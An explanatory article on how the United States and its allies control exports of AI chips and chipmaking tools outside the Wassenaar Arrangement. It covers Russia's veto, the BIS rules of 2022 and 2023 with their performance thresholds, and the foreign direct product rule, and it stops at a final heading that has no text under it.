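# How the United States and its allies control AI chips outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

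## The Wassenaar Arrangement and how export controls work

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agrees on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Each member then requires a licence, under its own law, to export anything on those lists. The group began work in 1996, has a small secretariat in Vienna and decides everything by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Its members include Russia but not China.

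In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips, which train and run large AI models, and of the machines that make advanced chips. It did so without a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, then asked the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to adopt matching rules. One explanation is that Russia, as a member, can block the Arrangement's decisions. The strength of this explanation depends on what a member can block, which is less than the word "veto" suggests.

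### Lists, licences and catch-all controls

A dual-use item is a good, program or piece of know-how with both civilian and military uses. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines the term more broadly to include terrorist and law-enforcement uses as well, according to *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress (Casey, 2023).

Governments use control lists to identify the items that concern them, describing each by technical limits such as a laser's power or a computer's speed. Exporters can measure these more easily than they can judge a buyer's intentions. The Wassenaar Arrangement has one list for munitions and another for more than 1,000 dual-use items, including electronics and computers.

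Listed items can still be exported, but the exporter must apply for a licence before shipping, and officials decide case by case. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's secretariat, they usually consider the destination and the security of its region, the sensitivity of the item, the buyer's credentials and the stated use. Officials may approve a machine for one country after a routine check but never approve the same machine for another.

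Control lists lag behind technology, so most export control systems also have a catch-all control, which lets a government require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end user or end use. An ordinary workstation needs no licence on technical grounds, for example, but a government can require one if it learns that the workstation is going to a missile laboratory. Catch-alls suit single suspicious orders but are a clumsy way to control a whole class of product, because somebody has to know about the end use first.

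### CoCom, the stricter predecessor

During the Cold War, the Western allies ran a tighter system, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. It started in January 1950 and eventually had 17 members, made up of most of NATO, Japan and Australia. Despite the word "multilateral" in its name, CoCom would now be called a plurilateral body, meaning a chosen group with shared interests.

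CoCom rested on a gentlemen's agreement, not a treaty. Its members kept the lists secret and wrote the agreed controls into their own laws. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) described how the system worked. The top tier of the industrial list held goods that members had agreed not to sell to the Communist states without special permission. A firm that wanted to sell one asked its government to seek an exception. Delegates met in Paris once a week to consider these requests, and approval had to be unanimous, so an American objection could hold up an individual French sale to a Soviet customer.

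CoCom rarely refused requests outright. In 1977 it turned down 31 of the 1,087 requests it handled, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. The United States also made the most requests, largely because its firms led the world in computers. The refusal rate probably understates the committee's influence, since governments settled many awkward cases privately or never submitted them.

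CoCom's decisions, however, were not legally binding, and a government could cite national interest and ship anyway, which happened about a dozen times in 30 years. A CIA paper on the committee described reliance on self-reporting as its greatest weakness: exporters had to tell their governments about a sale, and governments had to report it to the committee in Paris. American money helped to hold the group together at first. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that in 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, compared with about $1.8 billion of trade between Western and Eastern Europe. By 1955, the trade was worth more than the aid.

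### What the Wassenaar Arrangement asks of its members

After the Soviet collapse, the allies saw little point in an embargo against countries they were trying to bring into the world economy. CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to dissolve it, and it closed on 31 March 1994. The allies deliberately included Russia in its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the American and Russian presidents had agreed in April 1993 to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world market in high technology. Russia joined the negotiations in September 1995, alongside the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, and was one of 33 founding members in 1996. India became the 42nd member in 2017.

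The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, reproduced in its *Basic Documents* (2015), aims to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods and names no target country. Members agree to control everything on the two lists and to report certain transfers and refusals to one another. These commitments are political, and no court or penalty enforces them. Russia and Ukraine stated in a footnote that they view the dual-use list as a reference list for selecting goods of military value, so Russia's commitment to the list was looser than most members' from the beginning.

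Wassenaar has no equivalent of CoCom's weekly vote on individual sales. If Germany refuses a licence for a sensitive machine tool and tells the other members, Italy may still license an essentially identical sale to the same buyer. Italy only has to notify the others within 60 days, and only if it approves the sale within three years of the refusal. Casey quotes a senior State Department official who said in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM," and lists the lack of a licence review and of a formal rule against undercutting among the main differences between the two.

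Licensing under the Wassenaar Arrangement probably had to stay with national governments because its members include both Russia and the United States. A procedure like CoCom's would have given the two countries a vote on each other's exports. Leaving licensing to each government let members with opposed interests agree on which goods deserved scrutiny without agreeing on who should get them.

### How a proposal becomes a list entry, and what one member can block

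A member state proposes each new entry on the control list. Specialists from national governments review the proposal in the Experts Group, which the Netherlands has been chairing. They consider whether countries outside the group also make the item, whether governments could control its export in practice, whether the technical description is clear and objective, and whether another regime already covers it. Proposals that pass this review go to the Plenary, the annual meeting of all members, usually held in December. If all 42 members agree, the Arrangement publishes the revised list and each government amends its own law. The discussions are confidential, so outsiders rarely learn officially who objected to what.

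Updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists can be modest. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes that year, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no chips or chipmaking tools.

Under the consensus rule, any member can keep an item off the common list or block the removal of an outdated one, but it cannot block another member's national controls. The founding text makes the decision to allow or refuse a transfer "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", and it does not limit states to controlling items on the list. Ten members, or forty-one, may therefore adopt identical controls on the same day, each under its own law. Proponents of doing this systematically for items that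 Russia blocks call the idea "Wassenaar minus one".

In 2022, Russia could block a common Wassenaar rule on AI chips by objecting to it, but it could not stop the United States, the Netherlands or Japan from adopting their own rules.

The other members have no easy way to remove a member that objects. The founding text requires consensus to admit a state but has no procedure for expelling one. Every decision needs the agreement of all participating states, so on a plain reading, expelling Russia would require Russia's own consent.

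### One list entry in American, EU and Japanese law

A blocked proposal does not hurt all members equally, because their laws depend on the common list to different degrees. The entry for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light, shows the difference. In the common list it is 3.B.1.f, and it has long covered wafer-printing machines that meet either of two tests. One is a light source with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. The other is the ability to print features of 45 nanometres or less, which the entry calculates as

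smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, meet the first test easily. The best DUV machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, have a wavelength of exactly 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35. They miss the first test, and the formula gives 50 nanometres, so they narrowly miss the second as well. Any government that wanted to control them needed either a new common entry or a control of its own.

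The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, adds agreed entries to the US control list by regulation. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A ECCN categories*, a technology distributor's copy of that list, gives the entry as 3B001.f with the same two tests. BIS can also impose stricter controls without a Wassenaar decision, because the 2018 Act gives the executive standing authority to control dual-use exports. Congress declared in the Act that multilateral controls "are most effective", but did not make them a condition. The United States was already going further than its allies in 1979, when the Office of Technology Assessment found that it had the longest and strictest unilateral list in CoCom. When members fail to agree on a common entry, the United States can still impose its own controls, but it loses the parallel controls of other suppliers.

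The European Union has a single list, Annex I to its Dual-Use Regulation, where the lithography entry has the same number, 3B001.f. The European Commission normally updates the annex once a year, and each update binds all member states directly, according to its *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025). The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024 reached EU law only in November 2025. The next update, which included the decisions of December 2025, came into force on 20 November 2026, according to the software firm AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

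The source of the Commission's power matters more than the delay. The Commission may amend the annex to reflect commitments that member states have accepted, chiefly in regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. If Russia blocks an entry there, the Commission has no Wassenaar decision to add to the annex. Each of the 27 governments can still impose a national control on grounds of public security, but then a Dutch exporter may need a licence for a machine that a competitor elsewhere in the EU can ship without one.

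The Union as a whole did not find a way around its dependence on the Wassenaar Arrangement until 2025. The European Commission (2025) reported that in May of that year the member states informed it that they had all accepted further commitments, including as members of the Arrangement. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* points out that the update that followed was the first to include items the regimes had not agreed.

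Japan falls somewhere between the two. Its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a licence for goods listed in a cabinet order, and the trade ministry sets the technical limits by ordinance. The order's table has a separate row for electronics, including lithography machines. The government can amend these texts without a Wassenaar decision, and in 2023 it added chipmaking tools that were not on the Wassenaar list. Before that, it usually followed the international export control regimes, and agreement at Wassenaar gave ministers a neutral reason to restrict a trade that Japanese firms valued.

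Most entries on national export control lists come from multilateral lists that have been in place for decades, according to the guide *Revising export control lists* (2018). When a multilateral list stops being updated, governments that base their controls on it lose their usual trigger for legislation and some of their political cover, but the United States loses neither.

### American rules that follow goods abroad

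American export law also applies outside the United States. Even in the 1970s, a French firm that wanted to resell a product bought under an American licence had to apply to Washington again, as if it were a US firm. Two further rules extend American control to goods made in other countries.

The first depends on what a product contains. The de minimis threshold is the share of controlled American content above which a foreign-made item falls under US export rules. It is 25 per cent of the item's value for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few embargoed ones, and BIS sets it at zero for certain items. A German machine worth $1 million that contains $300,000 of controlled American parts is over the usual threshold, at 30 per cent, so its maker may need an American licence to sell it abroad. With $200,000 of such parts, the machine would be under the threshold.

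A product can also fall under American rules because of how it was made. The foreign direct product rule covers foreign-made items produced with specified American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. Suppose a factory in Taiwan uses American etching machines to make a chip and sells it to a buyer in China. The seller needs an American licence if BIS has extended the rule to that kind of chip and that destination or buyer, even though the chip has never been in the United States. BIS defines each version of the rule separately, so using American equipment does not by itself bring everything a factory makes under US control.

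### Who makes what

These rules have unusual force in the chip industry because a few countries dominate its main stages. American firms design most AI chips, with Nvidia well ahead of the rest. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones, and South Korean firms supply much of the specialised memory used alongside them. Chipmaking tools come mainly from three countries. In the United States, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are strong in deposition, etching and inspection. ASML in the Netherlands leads in lithography and is the only maker of EUV machines. Japan is home to Tokyo Electron, and its Nikon and Canon make DUV machines.

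Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so even a unanimous decision by the members would not have committed it to anything. The United States could control those chips because they depend on American designs and tools. Dutch and Japanese tools were harder to control because many contain too little American content to cross the de minimis threshold. A Chinese factory that lost its American suppliers could turn to Tokyo Electron or ASML for some of what it needed.

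## Russia's veto and whether it caused the change

The Netherlands and Japan both belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so a common entry on chipmaking tools would have narrowed that gap. Russia could have blocked such an entry, and it has blocked several others since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. These vetoes largely explain why the allies began to adopt shared lists of their own in 2024. They are a much weaker explanation for the American rules of October 2022, which came before any publicly reported Russian veto on chips.

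### What Russia has blocked

The Arrangement's meetings are confidential, so evidence about them comes from officials who spoke afterwards, nearly all from governments at odds with Russia, and from a few researchers who follow the meetings closely. The fullest record comes from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI also covers the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons. All of them decide by consensus. Russia belongs to the missile and nuclear groups but not to the Australia Group.

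SIPRI's yearbook names no Wassenaar entry that Russia blocked in 2022. Its chapter on that year, Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes*, counts 105 national proposals and describes a fair number of agreed changes. Proposals on quantum technologies and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) stayed under discussion, but Brockmann expected them to need more time "irrespective of the geopolitical situation". The clearer failures were in the missile and nuclear groups, whose members could not agree on a public statement. Wassenaar avoided that problem because its chair issues the annual statement without needing consensus among the members.

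The first specific report of a veto concerns 2023. *The multilateral export control regimes*, the following year's chapter by Brockmann and Héau, says that Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on certain quantum technologies. Their source is Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, who discussed it at a public event. Estevez was not neutral, since he wanted the controls, but he was in a position to know. The Netherlands also planned to propose an entry on advanced chipmaking tools, and its trade minister warned in March 2023 that Russia might block it. The warning does not show that Russia did so.

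Brockmann and Héau report that Russia also blocked agreement on chairs and public statements, but their examples come from the other regimes. The missile group finished 2023 without a public statement for the second year running and apparently without a chair for 2024–25. Brazil chaired the missile and nuclear groups at the same time for much of that period, because Russia seemed willing to accept so few candidates. Wassenaar, however, kept filling its posts. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, its members agreed in December 2022 on a Hungarian diplomat to head the secretariat, and India, Italy, Japan and South Korea then held the chair in successive years. Italy, Japan and South Korea had imposed sanctions on Russia.

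By 2024 European officials were describing a backlog of blocked control-list entries. That May, Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's trade commissioner, welcomed plans to put into EU law controls "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). His wording implies that negotiators had mostly settled the texts and lacked only Russia's consent. The Commission also wanted more uniform EU controls at the time, which gave it a reason to present the problem this way.

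SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the summary of its yearbook chapter on 2025, attributes the failure of "several control list additions" that year to a Russian veto. It says a growing number of states, and the EU, responded by adopting the controls themselves. The best public indication of what the items were comes from a European Parliament briefing. According to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), the briefing described the EU's 2025 update as covering technologies that Russia had blocked. The new categories included quantum computers, equipment for making and testing chips, and advanced computing circuits. This evidence is indirect, because what Russia blocked is inferred from what the EU adopted, but it suggests that by 2025 the blocked proposals included chips and chipmaking tools.

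Admitting new members also requires consensus. Montenegro began its application about ten years ago and considers that it has met every formal condition. A Montenegrin government document openly accuses Russia of "obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time", according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a reprint of a Radio Free Europe report. The European Commission has written that one participating country, which it did not name, also blocked Albania's accession.

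### What still passed

Members have nonetheless revised the lists every year since the invasion. The changes below come from Brockmann for 2022 and, for later years, from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023), *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) and statement for 2025.

| Year | Examples of agreed changes |
| --- | --- |
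| 2022 | New entries for certain submarine motors and supersonic flight technology; updated controls on high-performance computers and some lasers |
| 2023 | New controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components; updated controls on high-performance electronics |
| 2024 | New controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders used in 3D printing; a clearer entry on coated substrates for chipmaking |
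| 2025 | Updated or clearer entries on lasers, imaging sensors and ceramic composites; removal of some underwater vision and light systems |

Russia consented to new controls related to chipmaking and 3D printing in 2023 and 2024, although other proposals in those fields failed. The statements are too brief to show why some proposals passed and others did not.

The EU added the 2025 decisions to its own control list in an update the Commission announced on 14 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update also contained other commitments that member states had accepted within the Arrangement. The new items include equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks, which carry the pattern that an EUV machine prints, and machines that clean wafers one at a time. The 2025 chair's statement mentions neither,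 so they probably came from those other commitments and not from anything Russia had agreed to.

Russia may not be the only reason Wassenaar produced little in 2025. In March of that year, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, according to SIPRI. SIPRI now says the United States was "until recently" a leading member of the export control regimes.

### Russia's account of its conduct

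Russia has said little in public about its objections, and it does not have to, because the meetings are confidential. When Radio Free Europe asked the Russian embassy whether Moscow was keeping Montenegro out, and why, the embassy did not reply.

Most accounts of Russia's aims are second-hand. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), says Russia values membership for the international status it confers. It says Russia also wants to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it" and to veto proposals that might "harm its economic or security interests". A Russian academic article suggests similar aims. Revenko and Revenko, writing in the journal of the Russian foreign ministry's university, open their article on Russia's part in the Arrangement by saying the country needs to use everything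 it has available in the current military and political situation.

Sanctions give Russia a more concrete motive to block new entries. Brockmann notes that when the United States, the EU and others restricted exports to Russia in 2022, they based the restrictions partly on the regimes' control lists. The EU, for instance, bans exports to Russia of the dual-use goods on its common list, so any new Wassenaar entry that reaches that list becomes another item Russian buyers cannot get from Europe. Before the invasion, Russia could agree to a new entry and still hope to obtain licences for the item.

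### The last chip controls agreed with Russia

The best evidence that the veto mattered is the set of controls the members agreed on just before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Wassenaar Arrangement published a new list on 22 December 2021, nine weeks before the invasion. BIS adopted four of the new controls in a rule published on 15 August 2022. Three of the four concerned chips, and all but one took effect that day.

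The exception was a control on software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which followed on 14 October. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel that carries the current. This reduces leakage and lets manufacturers make the transistors smaller, so the design suits the most advanced chips. Two other controls covered gallium oxide and diamond, semiconductor materials that can work at higher voltages and temperatures than silicon. The fourth covered a combustion technology for gas turbine engines.

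In late 2021, Russia and every other member of the Wassenaar Arrangement accepted a control on software for the next generation of chips. By September 2024, the United States was adding controls on gate-all-around technology, quantum computers and chipmaking equipment outside the Arrangement, and several allies were adopting similar ones. This is roughly what one would expect if Russia's veto had pushed new chip controls out of the Arrangement.

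The members' agreement to control the design software covered by the August 2022 rule does not show that they would have agreed to control DUV lithography machines. China's chipmakers were not yet producing gate-all-around chips in volume, so controlling the software put little existing trade at risk, whereas ASML and Nikon were already selling DUV machines to Chinese factories.

### American pressure before the invasion

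The United States was already working outside the Arrangement before 2022. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and the Trump administration began pressing the Dutch to stop the sale. The licence expired in 2019 and they did not renew it. SWP, a foreign policy institute in Berlin, considers the campaign a rare success at a time when other countries generally refused to go along with American controls.

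Russia's veto had no bearing on this dispute. EUV machines were already on the common list because of their short wavelength, so ASML needed a licence to export them. The Arrangement leaves licensing decisions to the exporting state, so the United States had to ask the Dutch government to refuse the licence, however complete and up to date the list was.

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, prompted the United States to use a more forceful method. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its export blacklist. Foreign suppliers replaced American ones, and some American firms had an incentive to move production abroad to keep selling to Huawei. BIS responded by extending the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, narrowly in May 2020 and much more broadly that August. The August version covered any chip made with American equipment and bound for Huawei. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped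 supplying the company in September.

No Wassenaar entry could have done what the Huawei rule did, because entries describe goods by their technical features and do not single out a buyer, and because Taiwan is not a member. The rule also gave BIS a tested way to control foreign-made chips, which it used again in October 2022.

Congress opened the way to more controls of this kind with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies to control. According to SWP, the act also urges officials to consider dropping any unilateral controls that do not become multilateral, so Congress still saw agreement with other suppliers as the eventual goal.

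### Slow lists and reluctant members

The Arrangement was slow even when Russia was cooperating. Adding a technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS. The pandemic slowed it further, and members cancelled their 2020 plenary, according to SIPRI, though they still published a revised list that December. New fields such as quantum computing are also difficult to control this way, because a technical limit may be out of date by the time 42 governments accept it. Brockmann and Héau note that by 2023 members had been discussing controls on key emerging technologies for several years, and they treat geopolitical division as one of the causes of the delay.

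American frustration with the Arrangement began early. Casey records that soon after its creation some members of Congress doubted that it could coordinate controls aimed at particular countries. Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, argued that the post-Cold War structures for controlling advanced conventional weapons were "not fit for purpose today", while those against weapons of mass destruction remained viable. Russia also belongs to the nuclear and missile regimes, so its membership alone cannot explain the difference he saw.

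Ford's distinction bears on whether the other members would have supported American policy towards China. The Arrangement has no target country, but American aims by 2022 were more specific. In a speech that September, three weeks before the chip rules, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as semiconductors. Many members did not want to help with that. SWP found that European policymakers were reluctant to extend controls like those they had imposed on Russia to other countries. Many in Europe regarded a coalition against Chinese interests as a provocation that would endanger trade, and Germany in particular wanted to keep doing business with China. India and Turkey are also members, and under the consensus rule any one of these governments could have used a veto as Russia did.

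### Had Russia not been a member

The October 2022 rules would probably have looked much the same if Russia had never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement or had left in February 2022. BIS issued them on 7 October, almost eight weeks before the first plenary after the invasion, so the United States was not reacting to a formal defeat there. American negotiators may well have known from earlier expert meetings that Russia would object. But even without an objection, a proposal could not have reached the common list before December, and BIS had taken nearly eight months to start implementing the previous year's agreement, so an administration in a hurry would not have waited. The rules also singled out China, which a Wassenaar entry would not have done.

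The Australia Group is a rough comparison because it makes the same kind of decisions without Russia. In 2022 it strongly condemned the invasion, which the regimes that include Russia could not do, but its list changes were still small. That year it added four marine toxins, removed cholera toxin and adjusted some pathogen names, according to Brockmann. In 2023 it added one chemical and clarified the entry for toxic gas monitors, according to Brockmann and Héau. Chemical precursors change more slowly than chips, so the comparison proves little by itself, but it gives no reason to think Wassenaar would have been quick or ambitious without Russia.

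Without Russia, the members might have agreed to list DUV machines in 2023 or 2024. European reluctance to confront China would not necessarily have prevented this, because listing a machine commits a government only to requiring a licence. Germany or India could have accepted the entry and kept approving sales to Chinese buyers. The Dutch were prepared to propose controls on advanced tools, and their minister expected the objection to come from Russia.

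Such an entry would have given Dutch and Japanese ministers a neutral legal basis for their controls, and the European Commission could have added it to the EU list as usual. But it would not have committed any country to refusing exports to China, so the United States would still have had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan separately, as it had with EUV machines in 2019.

The veto explains the later lists much better. From 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Japan and others introduced national controls on quantum computers, advanced chip technology or both. SIPRI notes that members had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing at the Arrangement before adopting them at the national and EU levels. All 27 member states consented to the EU's version, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for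 2025* (2025). These governments were evidently willing to list the items, so most of the entries would probably have gone through Wassenaar if Russia had not objected, perhaps a year or two late. Some doubt remains about members that did not adopt the controls themselves, since they may have agreed with the entries or may have had objections that they did not need to raise once Russia had vetoed them.

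The invasion may have changed allied behaviour more than the vetoes did. In February 2022 the United States and 37 other countries agreed on sweeping export controls against Russia outside any formal regime. SWP calls this a watershed, because many of these governments, especially in Europe, had long avoided going beyond the Wassenaar lists. They were still wary of doing the same to China, but they had now written parallel controls outside the Arrangement and put them into force quickly.

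## The American rules of October 2022 on AI chips and chipmaking tools

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued rules that cut Chinese buyers off from the most powerful AI chips, certain tools for making advanced chips, and American help in running the factories that make them. US allies did not impose parallel controls at the time. BIS argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens.

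The tool restrictions took effect the same day, the restrictions on American staff on 12 October and the chip restrictions on 21 October. The public could comment only afterwards. BIS expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, including 1,600 for chips and computers containing them. Most would face a "presumption of denial", which in practice comes close to a ban. BIS promised to consider case by case applications to supply plants in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries.

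### The chip limits and Nvidia's A800

The chip limits appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip fell under the new entry only if it met two tests.

One test measured how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes a second, adding up all inputs and outputs but leaving out connections to working memory. Speed of this kind matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep sharing their results. The other test measured computing power:

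score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The limit was 4,800 for a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by its bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Multiplying by bit length puts fast, rough arithmetic and slower, more precise arithmetic on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Exporters had to use the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, excluding the higher figures that some manufacturers quote for calculations that skip zeros.

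Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4 per cent over the limit. Its links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit, so the A100 met both tests.

By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It still scored 4,992, but its transfer rate was below the threshold, so the new entry did not cover it. Training a large model on A800s took somewhat longer because the chips spent more time waiting for data from one another. Nvidia also made the H800 for China, a version of its faster H100 chip with slower links.

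### The October 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later. It had learned that some chips below the limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new limits, in force from 17 November 2023, have no transfer test, as the National Law Review and the law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out. BIS wrote in reply to one comment that it was keeping the test, but the limits do not include it. The A800's score of 4,992 was now enough by itself to require a licence.

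Dropping the transfer test created a new problem, because a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which is the computing score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It also renamed the score "total processing performance" and defined it more precisely. The limits for data-centre chips going to China became:

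| Total processing performance | Performance density | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

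The A100, for example, has 826 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. If a designer cut it into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, well under 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would still be about 6.04. If the designer cut it into four, each would score 1,248 and fall outside the limits, but a buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

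The lower tier discourages designs that sit just below the upper one. A chip scoring 2,000 avoids both tiers only if its density is below 3.2, so its area must exceed 625 square millimetres. The A100 delivers two and a half times that performance from an area only a third larger. Manufacturers could still sell such a chip in China, but it would have to use more silicon than its performance requires.

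BIS exempted chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres, to spare most gaming hardware. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China to other countries where it feared diversion, though it expected to approve applications for most of them. Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. BIS rewrote the country rules in 2025 and 2026.

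### What the same revision would have required at Wassenaar

If the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had put the 2022 chip limits on their common list, they could not realistically have revised them to cover the A800 before December 2023, because the chip appeared only weeks before the 2022 plenary and the experts would have had no time to review a new proposal. If BIS and the EU had then acted as quickly as they have on other Wassenaar lists, the revised limits would have entered American law in about August 2024 and EU law in late 2024.

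Acting alone therefore saved the United States only about nine months. BIS took a year to revise the rules, and throughout that time Nvidia could legally sell the A800 to most customers in China.

The need for consensus was probably a bigger obstacle than the schedule. Russia, or any other member that preferred the weaker limit, could have kept the A800 off the list by withholding its consent. Members could have let a technical committee adjust the numerical limits, but only if all of them had agreed to that in advance. BIS also based its revision partly on information from the intelligence agencies, which American officials would hardly have shared with a group that includes Russia.

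The slower procedure might have produced a better first draft, because the Experts Group might have noticed that the 2022 definition was unclear. Companies told BIS that the rule never defined an "operation" and that the industry did not use the term consistently. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote it with its technical advisory committee.

### Tools, factories and American staff

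The tool controls had two layers. BIS listed eleven kinds of machine that deposit thin films of metal on a wafer, and required a licence to sell them to anyone in China. One entry covers machines that can use tungsten or cobalt to fill, without gaps, holes that are less than 40 nanometres wide and more than five times as deep as they are wide.

The second layer depended on the factory. An exporter needed a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, if it knew that the item would help to develop or make chips at a Chinese plant producing any of the following:

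- logic chips, which do the calculating, at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or beyond, or with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres or less
- NAND, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* illustrates the two layers with SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. SMIC's 14 nanometre plants could expect to be refused American tools of every kind. Its 28 nanometre plants could still buy general-purpose tools but not the eleven listed ones. An exporter that did not know what a Chinese plant made needed a licence for any chipmaking equipment on the control list and for the related materials, software and technology. BIS applied similar rules to parts for building such tools in China, because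 Chinese firms could otherwise get around a ban on finished machines by buying the components and assembling them.

These controls covered only goods under American jurisdiction, so a Japanese machine with little American content fell outside them. But the rules also required "US persons" to get a licence before they shipped, helped to ship or serviced foreign items for an advanced Chinese chip plant, so an American engineer needed one to maintain such a machine there. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as American companies.

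BIS based its restrictions on Americans' work for certain Chinese chip plants on an existing power to stop Americans from supporting nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Normally the power applies only if the person knows about the weapons link. BIS argued that this is hard to know because China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, so it issued a general notice to all Americans that work for these plants could amount to support for weapons. Commenters called this an unprecedented shift of the burden onto the individual. BIS disagreed, citing a rule on rockets and drones that had applied for about 19 years and also covers exporters who cannot tell what their goods will be used for.

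The rule restricted Americans who worked for allied companies. One commenter pointed out that no ally had placed a similar restriction on its own citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Another warned that foreign employers would avoid hiring Americans, and that they could often replace an American employee without delaying a shipment. If so, the rule would disrupt Chinese plants at first and then mainly hurt American engineers. BIS revised the rule in October 2023 to make it easier for Americans to work for companies based in closely allied countries.

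### Reaching chips made in Taiwan

To reach the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, BIS wrote new versions of the foreign direct product rule it had used against Huawei. The version for AI chips applies when three things are true:

1. The chip meets the performance limits, or the product is a computer containing such a chip.
2. It is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose main equipment is.
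3. The seller knows that it is going to China, or into a computer or other equipment that is going there.

In practice almost every advanced chip plant meets the second condition, since none can do without American tools.

BIS also covered chips that Chinese companies design for themselves. A Chinese designer that develops an AI chip with American software needs an American licence to send the production files to a manufacturer abroad. Without this provision, a Chinese company could have designed its own equivalent of the A100 and had TSMC make it.

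Two further versions depend on the customer. One covers foreign-made items for any supercomputer in China capable of at least 100 petaflops, or 100 thousand trillion high-precision calculations a second. The other covers a wide range of foreign-made goods, even those below the new chip limits, for 28 Chinese organisations already on the US export blacklist. These include the AI company SenseTime and seven national supercomputing centres.

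Taiwan's government announced that it would support enforcement of these rules, according to CSIS. That helped because American officials cannot inspect shipments in Taiwan at will. But the rules did not depend on Taiwan's consent, because TSMC needed American tools, parts and software to keep operating, and BIS could have restricted its access to them.

### What BIS said about acting alone

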